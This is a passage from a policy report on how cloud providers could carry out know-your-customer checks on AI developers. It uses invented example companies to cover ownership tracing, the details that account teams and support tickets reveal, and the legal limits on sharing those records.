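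Duarte is the only person with 25 percent of Calder. A reviewer would normally calculate an individual's indirect stake by multiplying the percentages along the chain. The listed company owns 30 percent of Orrin, which owns 60 percent of Calder, so even someone who owned all of the listed company would have only 18 percent of Calder. Someone at Orrin might also have substantial control over Calder, but the provider would probably have to rely on Calder to disclose it.

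OFAC applies its 50 percent rule to each company in the ownership chain in turn, rather than multiplying the stakes. The two listed companies own half of Orrin, so Orrin counts as restricted, and so does its whole 60 percent stake in Calder. Multiplying would give only 30 percent, which is below the limit. If the listed companies owned 49 percent of Orrin, none of Orrin's stake in Calder would count. Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) says the BIS rule uses the same method.

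If "parent" means a company that owns more than half of another, Calder's ultimate parent is Orrin, because no company owns more than half of Orrin. Orrin has its headquarters in Singapore, so the licence requirement in the November 2026 rule does not cover Calder.

Now suppose the smaller listed shareholder sells 1 percent of Orrin, and Orrin moves its headquarters to Shanghai.

| Question | Before | After |
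|---|---|---|
| Who owns 25 percent of Calder? | Duarte | Duarte |
| Do listed parties own half of it? | Yes | No |
| Which company is the ultimate parent? | Orrin | Orrin |
| Where is that parent headquartered? | Singapore | Shanghai |

Calder is no longer subject to the Affiliates Rule but is now a restricted company under the remote-access rule. Its own shareholders, directors and address have not changed, and Orrin is still registered in the Cayman Islands.

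The provider's obligations also depend on which list the shareholders are on. If Orrin's two large shareholders had been on the SDN List, the provider would have had to refuse Calder's business from the start. Because they are on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would affect only what the provider exports to Calder. Under BIS's 2009 advice, rented computing may not count as an export.

### What the provider can find

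The provider's contracts cover a customer's affiliates without naming them, so they reveal little about its corporate family. Dun & Bradstreet's credit files can identify the company at the top of the family. Some companies also have a legal entity identifier, a code that financial regulators use to tell companies apart. These identifiers are listed in a free public database, and each company is asked to name the parent that includes it in its group accounts, though it can decline for several reasons. A reviewer might use either source to trace Calder to Orrin, but neither is likely to be up to date for a company set up last month.

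A provider can answer most of the questions about a company listed in the United States from its public filings. Pinterest's annual report gives the address of its main executive offices and lists its significant subsidiaries. Its proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote, names the directors, the senior executives and anyone with more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. Securities law also calls these large shareholders "beneficial owners", but there the term means anyone with the power to vote or sell the shares. Many are investment management companies, so a provider could not copy all the names onto a form for natural persons.

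The owners of private companies take more work to identify. Singapore's company register sells a profile of Velden's parent that lists its shareholders for a few dollars. Press releases usually name the lead investor in a funding round, and commercial databases collect these announcements, but they seldom give ownership percentages. American start-ups that raise money privately often file a short form with the securities regulator. The form lists the directors, executives and amount raised, but not the investors.

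If a hyperscaler has invested in a customer, its investment team has probably seen the customer's full list of shareholders, but confidentiality terms may stop the team from sharing it with compliance staff.

Item 4 is the easiest of the three to fill in, because company registers in Ireland and many other countries publish directors' names. Egan and Heim would also have providers look at those people's connections. The possible signs of high risk they list include a board with significant ties to a country of concern, and a director or senior manager who currently works with a research institution there. A register may list a director's other companies, but it will not include a visiting post at a university.

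### People behind funds, and control without shares

Suppose Singapore's register shows that an investment fund owns 35 percent of Velden's parent. The fund's managers decide how to vote the shares, but nearly all the money comes from pension funds, companies and rich individuals, whose names are usually confidential. The provider would know that the fund was a large shareholder but might not know whether any person behind it met the 25 percent test, or whether most of the money came from a fund controlled from a restricted country. A shareholder can also be a nominee, who holds shares in their own name for somebody else.

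A company can control a business through contracts instead of shares. Several large Chinese internet companies used this structure to list abroad. The listed company has contracts that let it direct a business in China and receive its profits, while a few individuals are the business's registered shareholders. A list of those shareholders would not include the company that controls the business.

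Lenders can have similar power. Suppose Velden's parent borrowed $80 million from an investor that can veto its budget, appoint two directors, and convert the loan into 40 percent of the shares next year. The investor owns no shares yet, so a search of the shareholders would miss it. If the investor took security over the company's assets, a public register of charges might name it, as in Ireland and the UK. Otherwise the provider would have to read the loan agreement, which it has no ordinary reason to request if Velden pays its cloud bills on time.

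The four tests give different results for these arrangements. A person who controlled the lender might have substantial control over Velden and so be a beneficial owner. Under the 50 percent rules, the loan would not count until it was converted into shares. According to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025), BIS still wanted exporters to look further into a company that shared board members with a listed party or showed other signs of that party's control.

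### The US reporting rule shrinks

Providers also can no longer expect help from a federal register of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, was supposed to make companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), the duty took effect on 1 January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies. Egan and Heim wrote before it took effect and cited it as a response to criminals' use of shell companies.

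In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026, and FinCEN announced that it would delete the information US persons had already reported. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about owners who are not US persons. A foreign investor can therefore set up a company in Delaware that does not have to report its owners to FinCEN.

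Removing the duty to report affected cloud providers less than it might seem, because FinCEN never opened its database to them. The database was meant for government agencies and, with the customer's consent, banks. The Corporate Transparency Act also remains law. National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026) notes that a later administration could restore the duty, and that the Supreme Court had not yet decided whether to hear a constitutional challenge to the Act.

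### Registers in the UK and the EU

The UK's register is free and open to anyone. British companies must name the people who own more than 25 percent of their shares or votes, or who control them in other ways. The register gives shareholdings in bands, such as more than 25 but not more than 50 percent. If a reviewer found two listed parties in that band, they would know that the two together own more than half. With only one, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the rule applies, because the party might own 26 percent, which wouldn't trigger it, or exactly 50, which would.

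In November 2025, the UK began requiring directors and these owners to verify their identities, with a year's transition for people already on the register. Verification makes it harder to register an invented person, but it does not prove that a real person owns the shares.

A 2018 EU directive required member states to let the public see who owned companies, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down this requirement as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. Ireland and other member states then closed their beneficial ownership registers to the general public. Ireland's ordinary company register is still open, so Velden's provider could find the Singapore shareholder there, but not necessarily the people who own or control it.

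A 2024 directive restored access to national ownership registers for people with a legitimate interest, and member states had until 10 July 2026 to put that part into national law. Journalists and researchers who work on financial crime can qualify, as can a business that is about to deal with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering. A cloud provider might fit that last description, but export control is a different purpose, so the provider would have to check whether each national register accepted its reason.

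### The suspended rule on affiliates

Before September 2025, the Entity List generally did not cover a listed company's subsidiaries if they were legally distinct from it. Mondaq estimates that the Affiliates Rule raised the number of restricted companies from a little over 3,000 on the two main BIS lists to tens of thousands, most of them not named on any list. The rule applied only to foreign companies, so a Delaware subsidiary of a listed company would not itself have become restricted.

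The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year after only about six weeks in force. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason for the new date. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects it to the US–China trade truce, under which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports in return. As of December 2026, providers do not have to apply the rule, but they may have to within weeks.

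Crowell & Moring also says that exporters must still follow the rule's "Red Flag 29", which requires them to find out how much of a customer a listed party owns. That is hard to reconcile with the extension, which suspends the rule's changes to the part of the regulations containing the red flag.

Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) argues that companies cannot comply with the rule without getting ownership information from the customer. This seems right for a private company like Calder, because the Cayman Islands do not publish Orrin's shareholders.

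### Information the customer gives its bank

A customer's bank has information about the customer's beneficial owners, but banks do not normally pass customer files to other companies, and a cloud provider's contracts and credit files usually contain no complete substitute. This is an objection to Egan and Heim's view that the information would probably be "readily attainable" because customers would already have it on hand for their banks.

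The objection is right about existing records, but Egan and Heim argued that the information would be easy to collect. Velden's finance director could send the provider the ownership chart she already prepared for the bank in Dublin. The US changes have not weakened this argument much. Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that the separate customer due diligence rule for banks still applies, and National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) predicts that banks will keep relying on their own checks as the federal database shrinks.

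A bank's file may still lack information that a provider needs. US banks may generally rely on a customer's statement of who its beneficial owners are, unless they have reason to doubt it. They verify the identity of each person the customer names but do not have to confirm that the customer has named everyone. A bank could have an accurate form for Calder and a copy of Duarte's passport, but no mention of Orrin's two listed shareholders.

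Egan and Heim's own list is longer and includes the company's articles of association and, for each beneficial owner and key manager, a date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. The provider would check these details against government registers. Customers may be less willing to send a provider their investors' home addresses than to send a chart.

The provider would also need to know when ownership changes. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to tell the Commerce Department how they made customers report such changes (Nixon Peabody 2024). Google's agreement with Snap requires notice only of a change of control. Suppose Velden had a similar agreement and its parent sold 20 percent of its shares to each of two new investors. Neither sale would necessarily count as a change of control, so the provider might not learn that the chart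 from March was wrong.

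## What account managers learn about the customer's plans

The provider's account team has a fairly good idea of what Velden plans to do with 4,000 AI chips, because it has spent weeks helping the company plan the work. An ownership chart would not show those plans. The team is the provider's best source for item 9, the customer's purpose, and it also learns some of item 12, the customer's safety and security practices.

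### Who works on a large account

Providers assign people in three jobs to most large accounts, although the titles vary. An account manager handles the commercial relationship. A solutions architect, an engineer who works alongside the sales staff, helps the customer design its system before it buys. Once the system is running, a technical account manager advises on maintaining and expanding it. Google Cloud calls its architects customer engineers, and Microsoft's closest equivalent to a technical account manager is a customer success account manager.

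AWS (2025) describes three support plans. The middle one, Enterprise Support, costs at least $5,000 a month and includes a designated technical account manager. The top one costs at least $50,000 a month and includes a designated team of experts. Fees rise with usage, but a customer like Velden, whose monthly bill is $8.6 million, could easily afford either minimum.

Amazon's job adverts give some idea of what account managers need to find out. According to Amazon's *Technical Account Manager, Enterprise Support* (2026), an advert for a London post, close relationships with customers allow the technical account manager to understand their business. The role described in another AWS advert calls for an understanding of customers' "outcomes and business goals" and includes project and launch planning. The Spanish bank Ibercaja, in a testimonial published by AWS, describes weekly meetings with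 its technical account manager. At that rate, Velden's technical account manager would meet the company about 100 times over two years.

| Job | What they need to know about Velden | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Account manager | Budget, next projects, how many chips it wants and when | To forecast and close sales |
| Solutions architect | Size of the model, amount of data, network and security needs | To design a cluster that works |
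| Technical account manager | Launch dates, busy periods, recurring faults | To keep the cluster running |

Velden has good reason to tell the truth about most of this. If it told the architect that it wanted to run a website, it would get a cluster too slow for training. It has no such reason to be truthful about the model's subject, because the same cluster would work as well for a model of batteries as for a model of proteins. The account team's notes are therefore better evidence of the kind of computing a customer plans than of what the computing is for.

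### Where the customer's purpose gets written down

Cloud providers limit how many machines of each type an account can start. AWS counts its limit for AI machines in virtual processors, and a machine with eight H100 chips has 192. To start 500 such machines on demand, Velden would need a limit of 96,000 virtual processors. Customers request a higher limit by opening a support case, which AWS allows even on its Basic plan. The request normally has room to describe the use case, where Velden might write "training materials models from April". Whoever handles the request mainly wants to know whether the provider has the machines and whether the account looks fraudulent.

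The account team would negotiate a reservation for a cluster the size of Velden's, but AWS lets customers book smaller blocks of AI chips online by choosing the hardware and dates, without explaining what the chips are for. A reservation can therefore specify precisely the compute a customer plans to use (item 10) and contain nothing on item 9.

Architecture reviews usually reveal more about what a customer's system is for. AWS Enterprise Support includes Well-Architected Reviews, which compare the system with AWS's recommended practices. The customer describes the system and answers questions such as who can log in and how it encrypts data. AWS documentation that uses older names for the support plans also describes help preparing for particular events, during which support staff gain "a deep understanding of your use case". A customer might ask for this help before launching a product.

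Most of the answers in a review come from the customer, but the provider's software can check some of them. AWS's Trusted Advisor tool checks for problems such as an administrator account without a second login step or storage that anyone on the internet can open. It can confirm that Velden has switched on a security setting, but not that Velden has given access to the right people.

Some ready-made AI services require customers to fill in a form describing their planned use. A company using Anthropic's models through AWS for the first time must give its name, website, intended users and planned use. Microsoft restricts some facial recognition features to customers who apply and describe their use. Velden wouldn't have to fill in either form to train its own model on rented chips, so a provider may have a clearer statement of purpose from a shop with a customer-service chatbot than from a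 company training a large model.

All these records contain the customer's account of its plans, which may be unverified. Egan and Heim accept that providers would find planned use hard to verify, partly because some sell "confidential compute", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. They suggest comparing the stated purpose with later usage patterns and reviewing the customer again if it buys more computing than its project should need. This works only if someone has recorded the project's expected size. A reviewer could compare Velden's later orders with "4,000 chips for two years to train battery models", but would learn little by comparing them with "AI workload".

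### What providers receive from OpenAI and Anthropic

Providers know far more about the plans of the largest AI developers, in which several of them have invested. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, ordered five companies to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), is based on documents the companies submitted up to September 2024. The staff removed the names from many findings to protect confidential information, so readers often learn that at least one provider received something but not which one.

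Providers had access to technical information well beyond what an architecture review would cover, including specifications for the developers' newest models and their methods for building, testing and deploying them. In at least one partnership, employees spent most of their time working inside the other company. One of the five companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. At least one provider could also see its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

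Providers received financial information too. One saw weekly revenue trends and updates on its partner's customers, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. Another document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need.

Customers' forecasts are not always reliable. One provider complained in an internal document that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its scarce AI chips, and mentioned "hoarding behavior". A customer that expects a shortage has a reason to ask for more than it needs, so its forecast can overstate the work it has planned.

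Some providers could also see how the developers were run. At least one partnership let the provider's executives advise the developer, and one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. When it gave up the seat, a company spokesperson said that Microsoft would continue to receive information and that regular stakeholder meetings would help strengthen collaboration "across safety and security". These exchanges could cover part of item 12, but the companies have not published what they discuss.

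Together, this information would let a provider answer most questions about a developer's purpose and planned computing. But the people who received it wanted to improve the provider's own models, design chips or decide where to build data centres. The FTC was studying competition and did not examine whether compliance staff saw any of the information.

The investigation found signs that providers connect the work of different departments when they have a commercial reason to. One had said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract, but documents from several of the companies suggested that they saw investments and cloud contracts as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership.

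The FTC staff cautioned against assuming that other cloud customers have similar arrangements. Velden has no investment from its provider, so no contract requires it to share its revenue figures or training methods.

### How the partnerships changed in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft (2025) announced new terms with OpenAI in October 2025, when it owned about 27 percent of the company. It kept rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. It also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first.

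OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. That right would have given Microsoft early notice when OpenAI wanted to buy computing elsewhere. Under the new terms, Microsoft still knew a lot about OpenAI's technology but knew less than before about where OpenAI would use it.

OpenAI (2026) announced in February that it would use two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. The two companies also planned to develop customised models for Amazon's products, and Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. These arrangements gave Amazon, a second hyperscaler, many of the same reasons to follow OpenAI's plans.

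OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again in April. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder, but its licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement mentions rights to models and products but not to research methods, so it is unclear whether the 2025 terms on those methods still apply.

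Anthropic and Amazon expanded their partnership the same month. Anthropic said it was already using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude, and it secured up to five gigawatts of capacity. Mint's *Explained*, an article on Anthropic's stock market filing, reports that Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes and that Amazon has no board seat or board observer.

Amazon can also learn about Anthropic's computing capacity by financing the company. It has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion that depend on Anthropic reaching certain levels of capacity, so it will have to track that capacity to know when to pay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic made 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The three companies bill the customers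 who buy through them, and Anthropic warns investors in its filing that the companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

Even plans on this scale can change within weeks. By early November, an amended filing had raised Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Google's account team presumably knew about the extra $6.8 billion before the public did, but Amazon's and Microsoft's may have learned of it from the filing. OpenAI and Anthropic both spread their work among several providers, so no account team is likely to know all of either company's plans.

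### When an established customer starts training models

An account manager's notes can help a cloud provider discover that a customer outside the AI industry has started training AI models in its existing account. The notes are less useful for this with a customer like Anthropic, because Amazon already knows that it trains models.

Brannock Freight, another invented company, has used the same provider for nine years to track its lorries and run its warehouses. It spends $60 million a year on cloud services, but its latest contract commits it to $80 million, so it is about to pay $20 million for computing it will not use. The provider's account manager suggests an AI project. Brannock's small research group rents 1,000 H100s for a year, which costs about $26 million at $3 per chip-hour and raises the company's spending above the minimum.

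The chips have a capacity of 15.8 million TPP, well above the threshold in the November 2026 rule. But the existing contract covers them, so the lawyers have nothing to negotiate. The finance department has nine years of on-time payments on file. The compliance team screened Brannock long ago and has no new name to check.

The account team is therefore the only group likely to notice the change, and to them it looks like good news. They know Brannock's warehouses and its Christmas rush very well, and may assume the research group is training a model to plan delivery routes. The group could instead be training a general-purpose model it hopes to sell. The account manager's note might read "AI project, uses up commitment" in either case.

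Egan and Heim want providers to start their checks before a customer crosses a compute threshold, which they suggest setting initially at the amount of computing used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A common outside estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent of full speed, Brannock's chips would perform about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so Brannock would cross the threshold after about 19 months if it renewed the rental.

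Brannock would then have to explain its purpose, perhaps for the first time since it opened the account. Until then, the provider could compare Brannock's usage only with a nine-year-old description of warehouse software. Anyone who looked would see the difference, but many established customers have started AI projects since 2023, and most of those projects are harmless.

### Safety questions an account team has no reason to ask

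A provider has commercial reasons to care about some parts of item 12. Thieves who stole an administrator's password could run up a huge bill on the customer's account, and the customer might blame the provider. Account teams therefore ask about logins, encryption and network access, and an architecture review records the answers.

Account managers have much less reason to ask what a customer's model can do. Developers of very capable models test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, but the results do not affect how many chips the customer needs or whether it will pay. Velden's technical account manager could do an excellent job for two years without knowing whether Velden had run any such tests.

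The same goes for most questions about protecting model weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of Velden's weights can run the model without Velden's permission. The provider can see whether Velden's storage is encrypted but would not ordinarily ask which files contain the weights, how many employees can copy them, or whom Velden would tell after a theft. AWS's agreement makes customers responsible for securing their own content.

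An account manager who asked a developer for the results of its latest tests or a list of people with access to its weights might harm the relationship. Anthropic's filing describes its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and a developer might reasonably wonder why a competitor wanted that information.

A provider has good reason to test a customer's model if it sells the model or builds it into its own products. If OpenAI's models behaved badly inside Microsoft's office software, users would complain to Microsoft. Amazon has a similar reason to test the Claude models it sells through AWS. Velden's provider does not sell Velden's battery model, so it would not have this incentive.

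The records an account team normally sees can also show little sign of serious problems. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's filing revealed a month-long pause in AI training and security failures involving four models. A provider might notice a pause if thousands of chips fell idle, but a developer can use the chips for other work, and idle chips would not explain why training had stopped.

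Egan and Heim would have providers seek confirmation of a customer's safe-development practices, including cybersecurity standards, if the US government made AI companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. This would give account teams or compliance staff a reason to ask about those practices. The confirmation would be the customer's own statement, so the provider would need test reports or an independent audit to verify it.

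### What the provider knows in law

Much of what an account team learns is in meeting notes, emails and the team's memories. Account teams generally work in departments that exist to increase sales. Taro, a careers website, places technical account managers in AWS's sales and marketing organisation and mentions "driving revenue and adoption", but an AWS advert on Jobijoba, another careers website, describes the job as "not a sales role". Both descriptions could be accurate if technical account managers have no sales targets but work closely with colleagues who do.

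Account managers at business software companies commonly earn part of their pay from the sales they make, though the hyperscalers do not publish detailed pay plans. Being paid this way could discourage even an honest account manager from asking who will use the chips, because the question might delay an order and asking it brings no obvious reward.

Suppose Velden's account manager hears on a call that a battery maker in Shenzhen wants Velden to train a version of the model for it. She writes "Large Asian customer, needs 1,000 more chips by June" in the sales database. In May she moves to another account, and her successor has only that note, which doesn't name the battery maker or mention the version of the model it wants.

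If the cluster is outside the United States, the provider may now have a problem under the November 2026 rule, which covers training a model for a restricted company. Velden would be doing that, and the 1,000 extra H100s are enough to exceed the rule's threshold. The provider could not safely argue that its compliance team had never heard of the battery maker. Jones Day notes that the rule uses the export regulations' existing definition of knowledge. Under that definition, officials can infer that someone was aware a circumstance was highly probable if they consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

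In its know-your-customer guidance, BIS warns that an employee's knowledge can count as the company's, and advises companies to make sure that responsible senior officials can evaluate what employees know. It also tells companies not to instruct sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. A provider therefore can't protect itself by keeping its account managers ignorant.

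Providers can also take less reassurance from BIS's 2009 opinion about work they cannot see, because a customer can tell its account manager what the provider's software does not show.

A high probability means more than a vague suspicion, so a remark that Velden had "interest from China" would probably not be enough. It is less clear what happens if the facts are spread among several employees. The account manager might know about the company in Shenzhen, while the architect knows that the extra chips will train a separate model and the capacity planner knows that the chips are in Ireland. In a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, a US appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees of the Bank of New England knew. Other courts have been more cautious, and it is uncertain how a court would treat a cloud provider.

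A provider can search its old notes and emails after it learns of a problem, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it reviewed its work for an Israeli military customer. But the November 2026 rule requires the licence before the restricted use begins, so in Velden's case someone would have to connect the three facts before June.

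## Support tickets and the limits on using them

Velden's account manager learns about the company's plans, but support engineers usually hear from Velden when a machine has failed. Velden then has good reason to explain what the machine was doing. A support ticket, which AWS and Google Cloud call a case, records the exchange. It can contain evidence on several of the twelve due diligence items, but the provider may not be free to use it for due diligence.

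### What goes into a ticket

AWS's *Create a support case from a support interaction* asks for a subject, a description, the affected service and a way to contact the customer. Customers on the larger support plans can add up to ten other email addresses. A Microsoft form that an AI agent fills in while talking with the customer also asks for a country and time zone.

The provider then needs to find the fault. Google Cloud's *Best practices for working with Customer Care* asks customers for the exact time the fault began, the data centre zone, and the identifiers of the affected projects and machines. For network faults, it also suggests noting who controls the computers at each end of the connection.

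Customers also choose a severity level based on the harm to their business. AWS's *Case management* promises Enterprise Support customers a first response within 15 minutes if a critical system is down, but allows 24 hours for a general question. Customers therefore have a reason to exaggerate the harm, and AWS asks them to save the highest level for faults that have no workaround or that directly affect live applications.

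A support ticket's description is free text. *CreateCase*, AWS's documentation for opening cases by software, lists a limit of 8,000 characters. Customers can attach error logs and screenshots. AWS automatically removes secret keys and all but the last four digits of card numbers.

Microsoft lets its engineers use some diagnostic information in every support case, including the names and settings of the customer's machines, recent changes to them and the layout of the network. The engineers need the customer's consent to collect sign-in records, logs from inside a machine or screenshots of its console. For some faults, Microsoft also asks whether it may examine a machine's memory, which could contain pieces of the training data.

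Urgent cases often lead to a call. Google Cloud invites the customer to a video meeting, where the customer's engineers could share their screens. AWS asks customers to provide a conference line and record the outcome in the case. If nobody writes down what the support engineer saw on a shared screen, a later reviewer won't find it in the ticket.

### A training job that keeps failing

In the third week of Velden's training run, its head of infrastructure opens this ticket.

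| Field | Velden's entry |
|---|---|
| Contact | Aoife Kearns, with a mobile number and two colleagues copied in |
| Machines affected | 500, with eight H100s each, in one Irish data centre |
| Start of the fault | 21 April, 14:05 UTC |
| Description | "Training job stops every hour or two. Chips time out while exchanging results. Same job ran for a day on 400 machines." |
| Already tried | Restarted from the last saved copy four times; replaced 12 machines |
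| Business impact | "Critical. Run must finish by 30 June for a customer demonstration." |
| Attachments | Error logs from 12 machines; the job's configuration file |

When one chip stops responding, the others wait for its results until a time limit expires and then report errors. The support engineer compares the logs, finds the machine that stopped responding first and has a technician replace its network cable.

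By then she knows that all 4,000 chips are running one job, which she could not have learned from Velden's invoice. She also knows when the run has to finish and, from the logs, which software Velden uses.

The configuration file may contain the most useful evidence. Suppose it sets the model's size at 100 billion weights and the training data at 16 trillion tokens, or small pieces of data. A common rule of thumb for large language models multiplies the two figures together and then by six:

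6 × (1.0 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Velden's chips would need about 70 days at 40 percent of full speed. The total is roughly a tenth of SB 1047's threshold and applies to a single model, a fact the provider could not establish from its bills.

Sixteen trillion tokens is also far more than people have written about batteries. An engineer who noticed this might suspect that Velden was training a broader model, though Velden could have generated the data by simulation.

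The ticket doesn't show what the finished model will be able to do, because a protein model could fail with the same error messages. It mentions a customer but doesn't give the customer's name. If Velden had copied in someone from the battery maker in Shenzhen, the email address would have been a clue to the end user. Google Cloud's *Create and manage support cases* explains how customers can let people outside their organisation follow a case by email, so other tickets may contain such clues. But a support engineer has little reason to look for them.

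### Why tickets are weak evidence

The provider had this information only because the cable failed. Failures are common in large clusters. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, Velden would have about two a day.

Most machine failures don't have to result in an informative support ticket. An experienced team writes software that detects a failed machine, replaces it with a spare and restarts the job from the last saved copy. When the team does contact the provider, it may send only the machine's identifier and an error code. Companies that train the largest models tend to have such teams, so the provider may learn less from their tickets than from those of a beginner with a few hundred chips.

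Customers also decide what to disclose in a ticket. AWS tells them to leave out passwords and keys and to check log files for personal information before attaching them. A customer checking its logs could remove the project's name at the same time. Velden can get the cable replaced without explaining what the model is for.

AWS asks customers to describe their purpose when a ticket concerns general guidance or new features, so a customer reporting a fault could reasonably leave it out.

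Searching the tickets is difficult too. A reviewer who searched for "protein" would find tickets from food companies and hospitals, and would miss one from an engineer who wrote only "folding run". Language models can now sort this kind of text much more cheaply than people can, but they cannot recover details the customer left out. Google Cloud already uses one to fill in case forms from a customer's conversation.

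### What the providers' terms permit

The permitted uses of a record depend on the provider and on which of the four classes of data the record belongs to. The table leaves out customer content, which has tighter limits.

| Record | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support data | Support, improvement, marketing, credit risk, preventing fraud and abuse, legal duties | Delivering, repairing and improving services; business operations | Delivering services, support, security, preventing fraud and abuse, legal duties |
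| Usage records | Billing, support and improvement; an older agreement adds investigating fraud and breaches | As above, if the record contains personal data | As above |
| Account information | Same purposes as support data | As above, if the record contains personal data | As above, plus billing |

AWS's terms are the broadest in some respects. Its privacy notice lets it use personal information for marketing, so a ticket from Kearns could lead to a sales email. Microsoft rules out using its customers' data for advertising, market research or profiling users. But AWS promises not to use a customer's content or identifiable usage records to compete with the customer's products.

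None of the three includes due diligence on AI developers among its listed purposes. A provider would have to rely on a related purpose, such as preventing abuse or obeying the law. The wording that applies may also depend on when the customer signed. Microsoft (2026) published a new edition of its data protection addendum in November, but existing subscriptions normally stay on the old edition until they renew.

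These terms mostly cover information about people, so Google Cloud's definition of Service Data would include Kearns's phone number but not the fact that Velden uses 500 machines. For facts about the company alone, the confidentiality clause in its contract usually matters more.

The confidentiality clause in AWS's standard agreement protects only AWS's information, which includes even the existence of its discussions with a customer. Velden's lawyers would almost certainly negotiate a mutual clause. Such clauses typically let each company use the other's information to carry out or enforce the contract, show it to employees who need it, and disclose it when the law requires.

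### Reading a ticket for a new reason

The support engineer may read Velden's ticket because Velden sent it to her, but a compliance analyst needs a separate permitted reason to open it.

Suppose he is checking whether Velden is training a model for the battery maker in Shenzhen. The November 2026 rule makes that a question of export law, which Velden has promised in its contract to obey, so a mutual confidentiality clause would probably allow the check. He has a weaker case for checking whether Velden has moved from batteries to proteins, because that change breaks no law and none of the standard terms.

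Microsoft may find it harder than AWS or Google Cloud to use the ticket to assess Velden, because it handles support data largely on the customer's instructions and Velden has not asked for such an assessment. If the ticket contains personal data and Microsoft departs from those instructions for its own purposes, EU law treats Microsoft as responsible for the new use and requires it to have its own legal basis.

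### Combining records from different departments

Providers already combine some records to fix faults. Google Cloud asks customers with a long-running problem to write a summary and share it with their account team, which can pass it to particular support specialists. According to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' terms, Google also combines Service Data with data from its other products.

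A due diligence file would combine much more, such as Kearns's tickets, her sign-in times, the account manager's notes and the names of Velden's investors. Someone at the provider would have to approve this new use. Microsoft's *Understand data lifecycle* describes a Customer Data Governance Board that maintains company-wide rules on how Microsoft may use customers' data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the parts of the file about identifiable people. A company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it for an incompatible purpose unless the person consents or EU or national law provides for the new use. To judge compatibility, the company considers how closely the purposes are linked, what the person would expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person and what safeguards it has.

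Kearns gave her phone number so that someone could call her about a broken cluster, and she might not expect it to end up in an investigation of her employer's shareholders. The provider could avoid much of this problem by telling the compliance team only that Velden is using 500 machines for a single training run. It could not leave out the beneficial owners, because the purpose of a beneficial ownership check is to identify them.

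The November 2026 rule does not settle the matter in Europe either. The GDPR lets companies process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only if EU or member state law imposes it. A provider would probably argue instead that it has a "legitimate interest" in complying with US export rules. It would then have to show that the processing is necessary and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

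### Giving records to a government

The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from knowingly volunteering records about a customer to a US government agency, unless an exception applies. Customers can sue a company that does so. The law seems to cover cloud providers, although few courts have considered rented AI clusters.

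The Act does not stop the provider's departments from sharing records with each other. It also doesn't generally stop the provider from giving non-content records to another company, so Velden's provider could send Velden's usage figures to a competitor more easily than to BIS. Antitrust law and the confidentiality clause might still prevent the provider from sending them to a competitor.

The main exceptions apply when the customer consents, when the provider needs to protect its own rights or property, or when the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A message describing a plan to release a virus next week would probably qualify as such an emergency, but a remark about proteins would not fit any of the exceptions.

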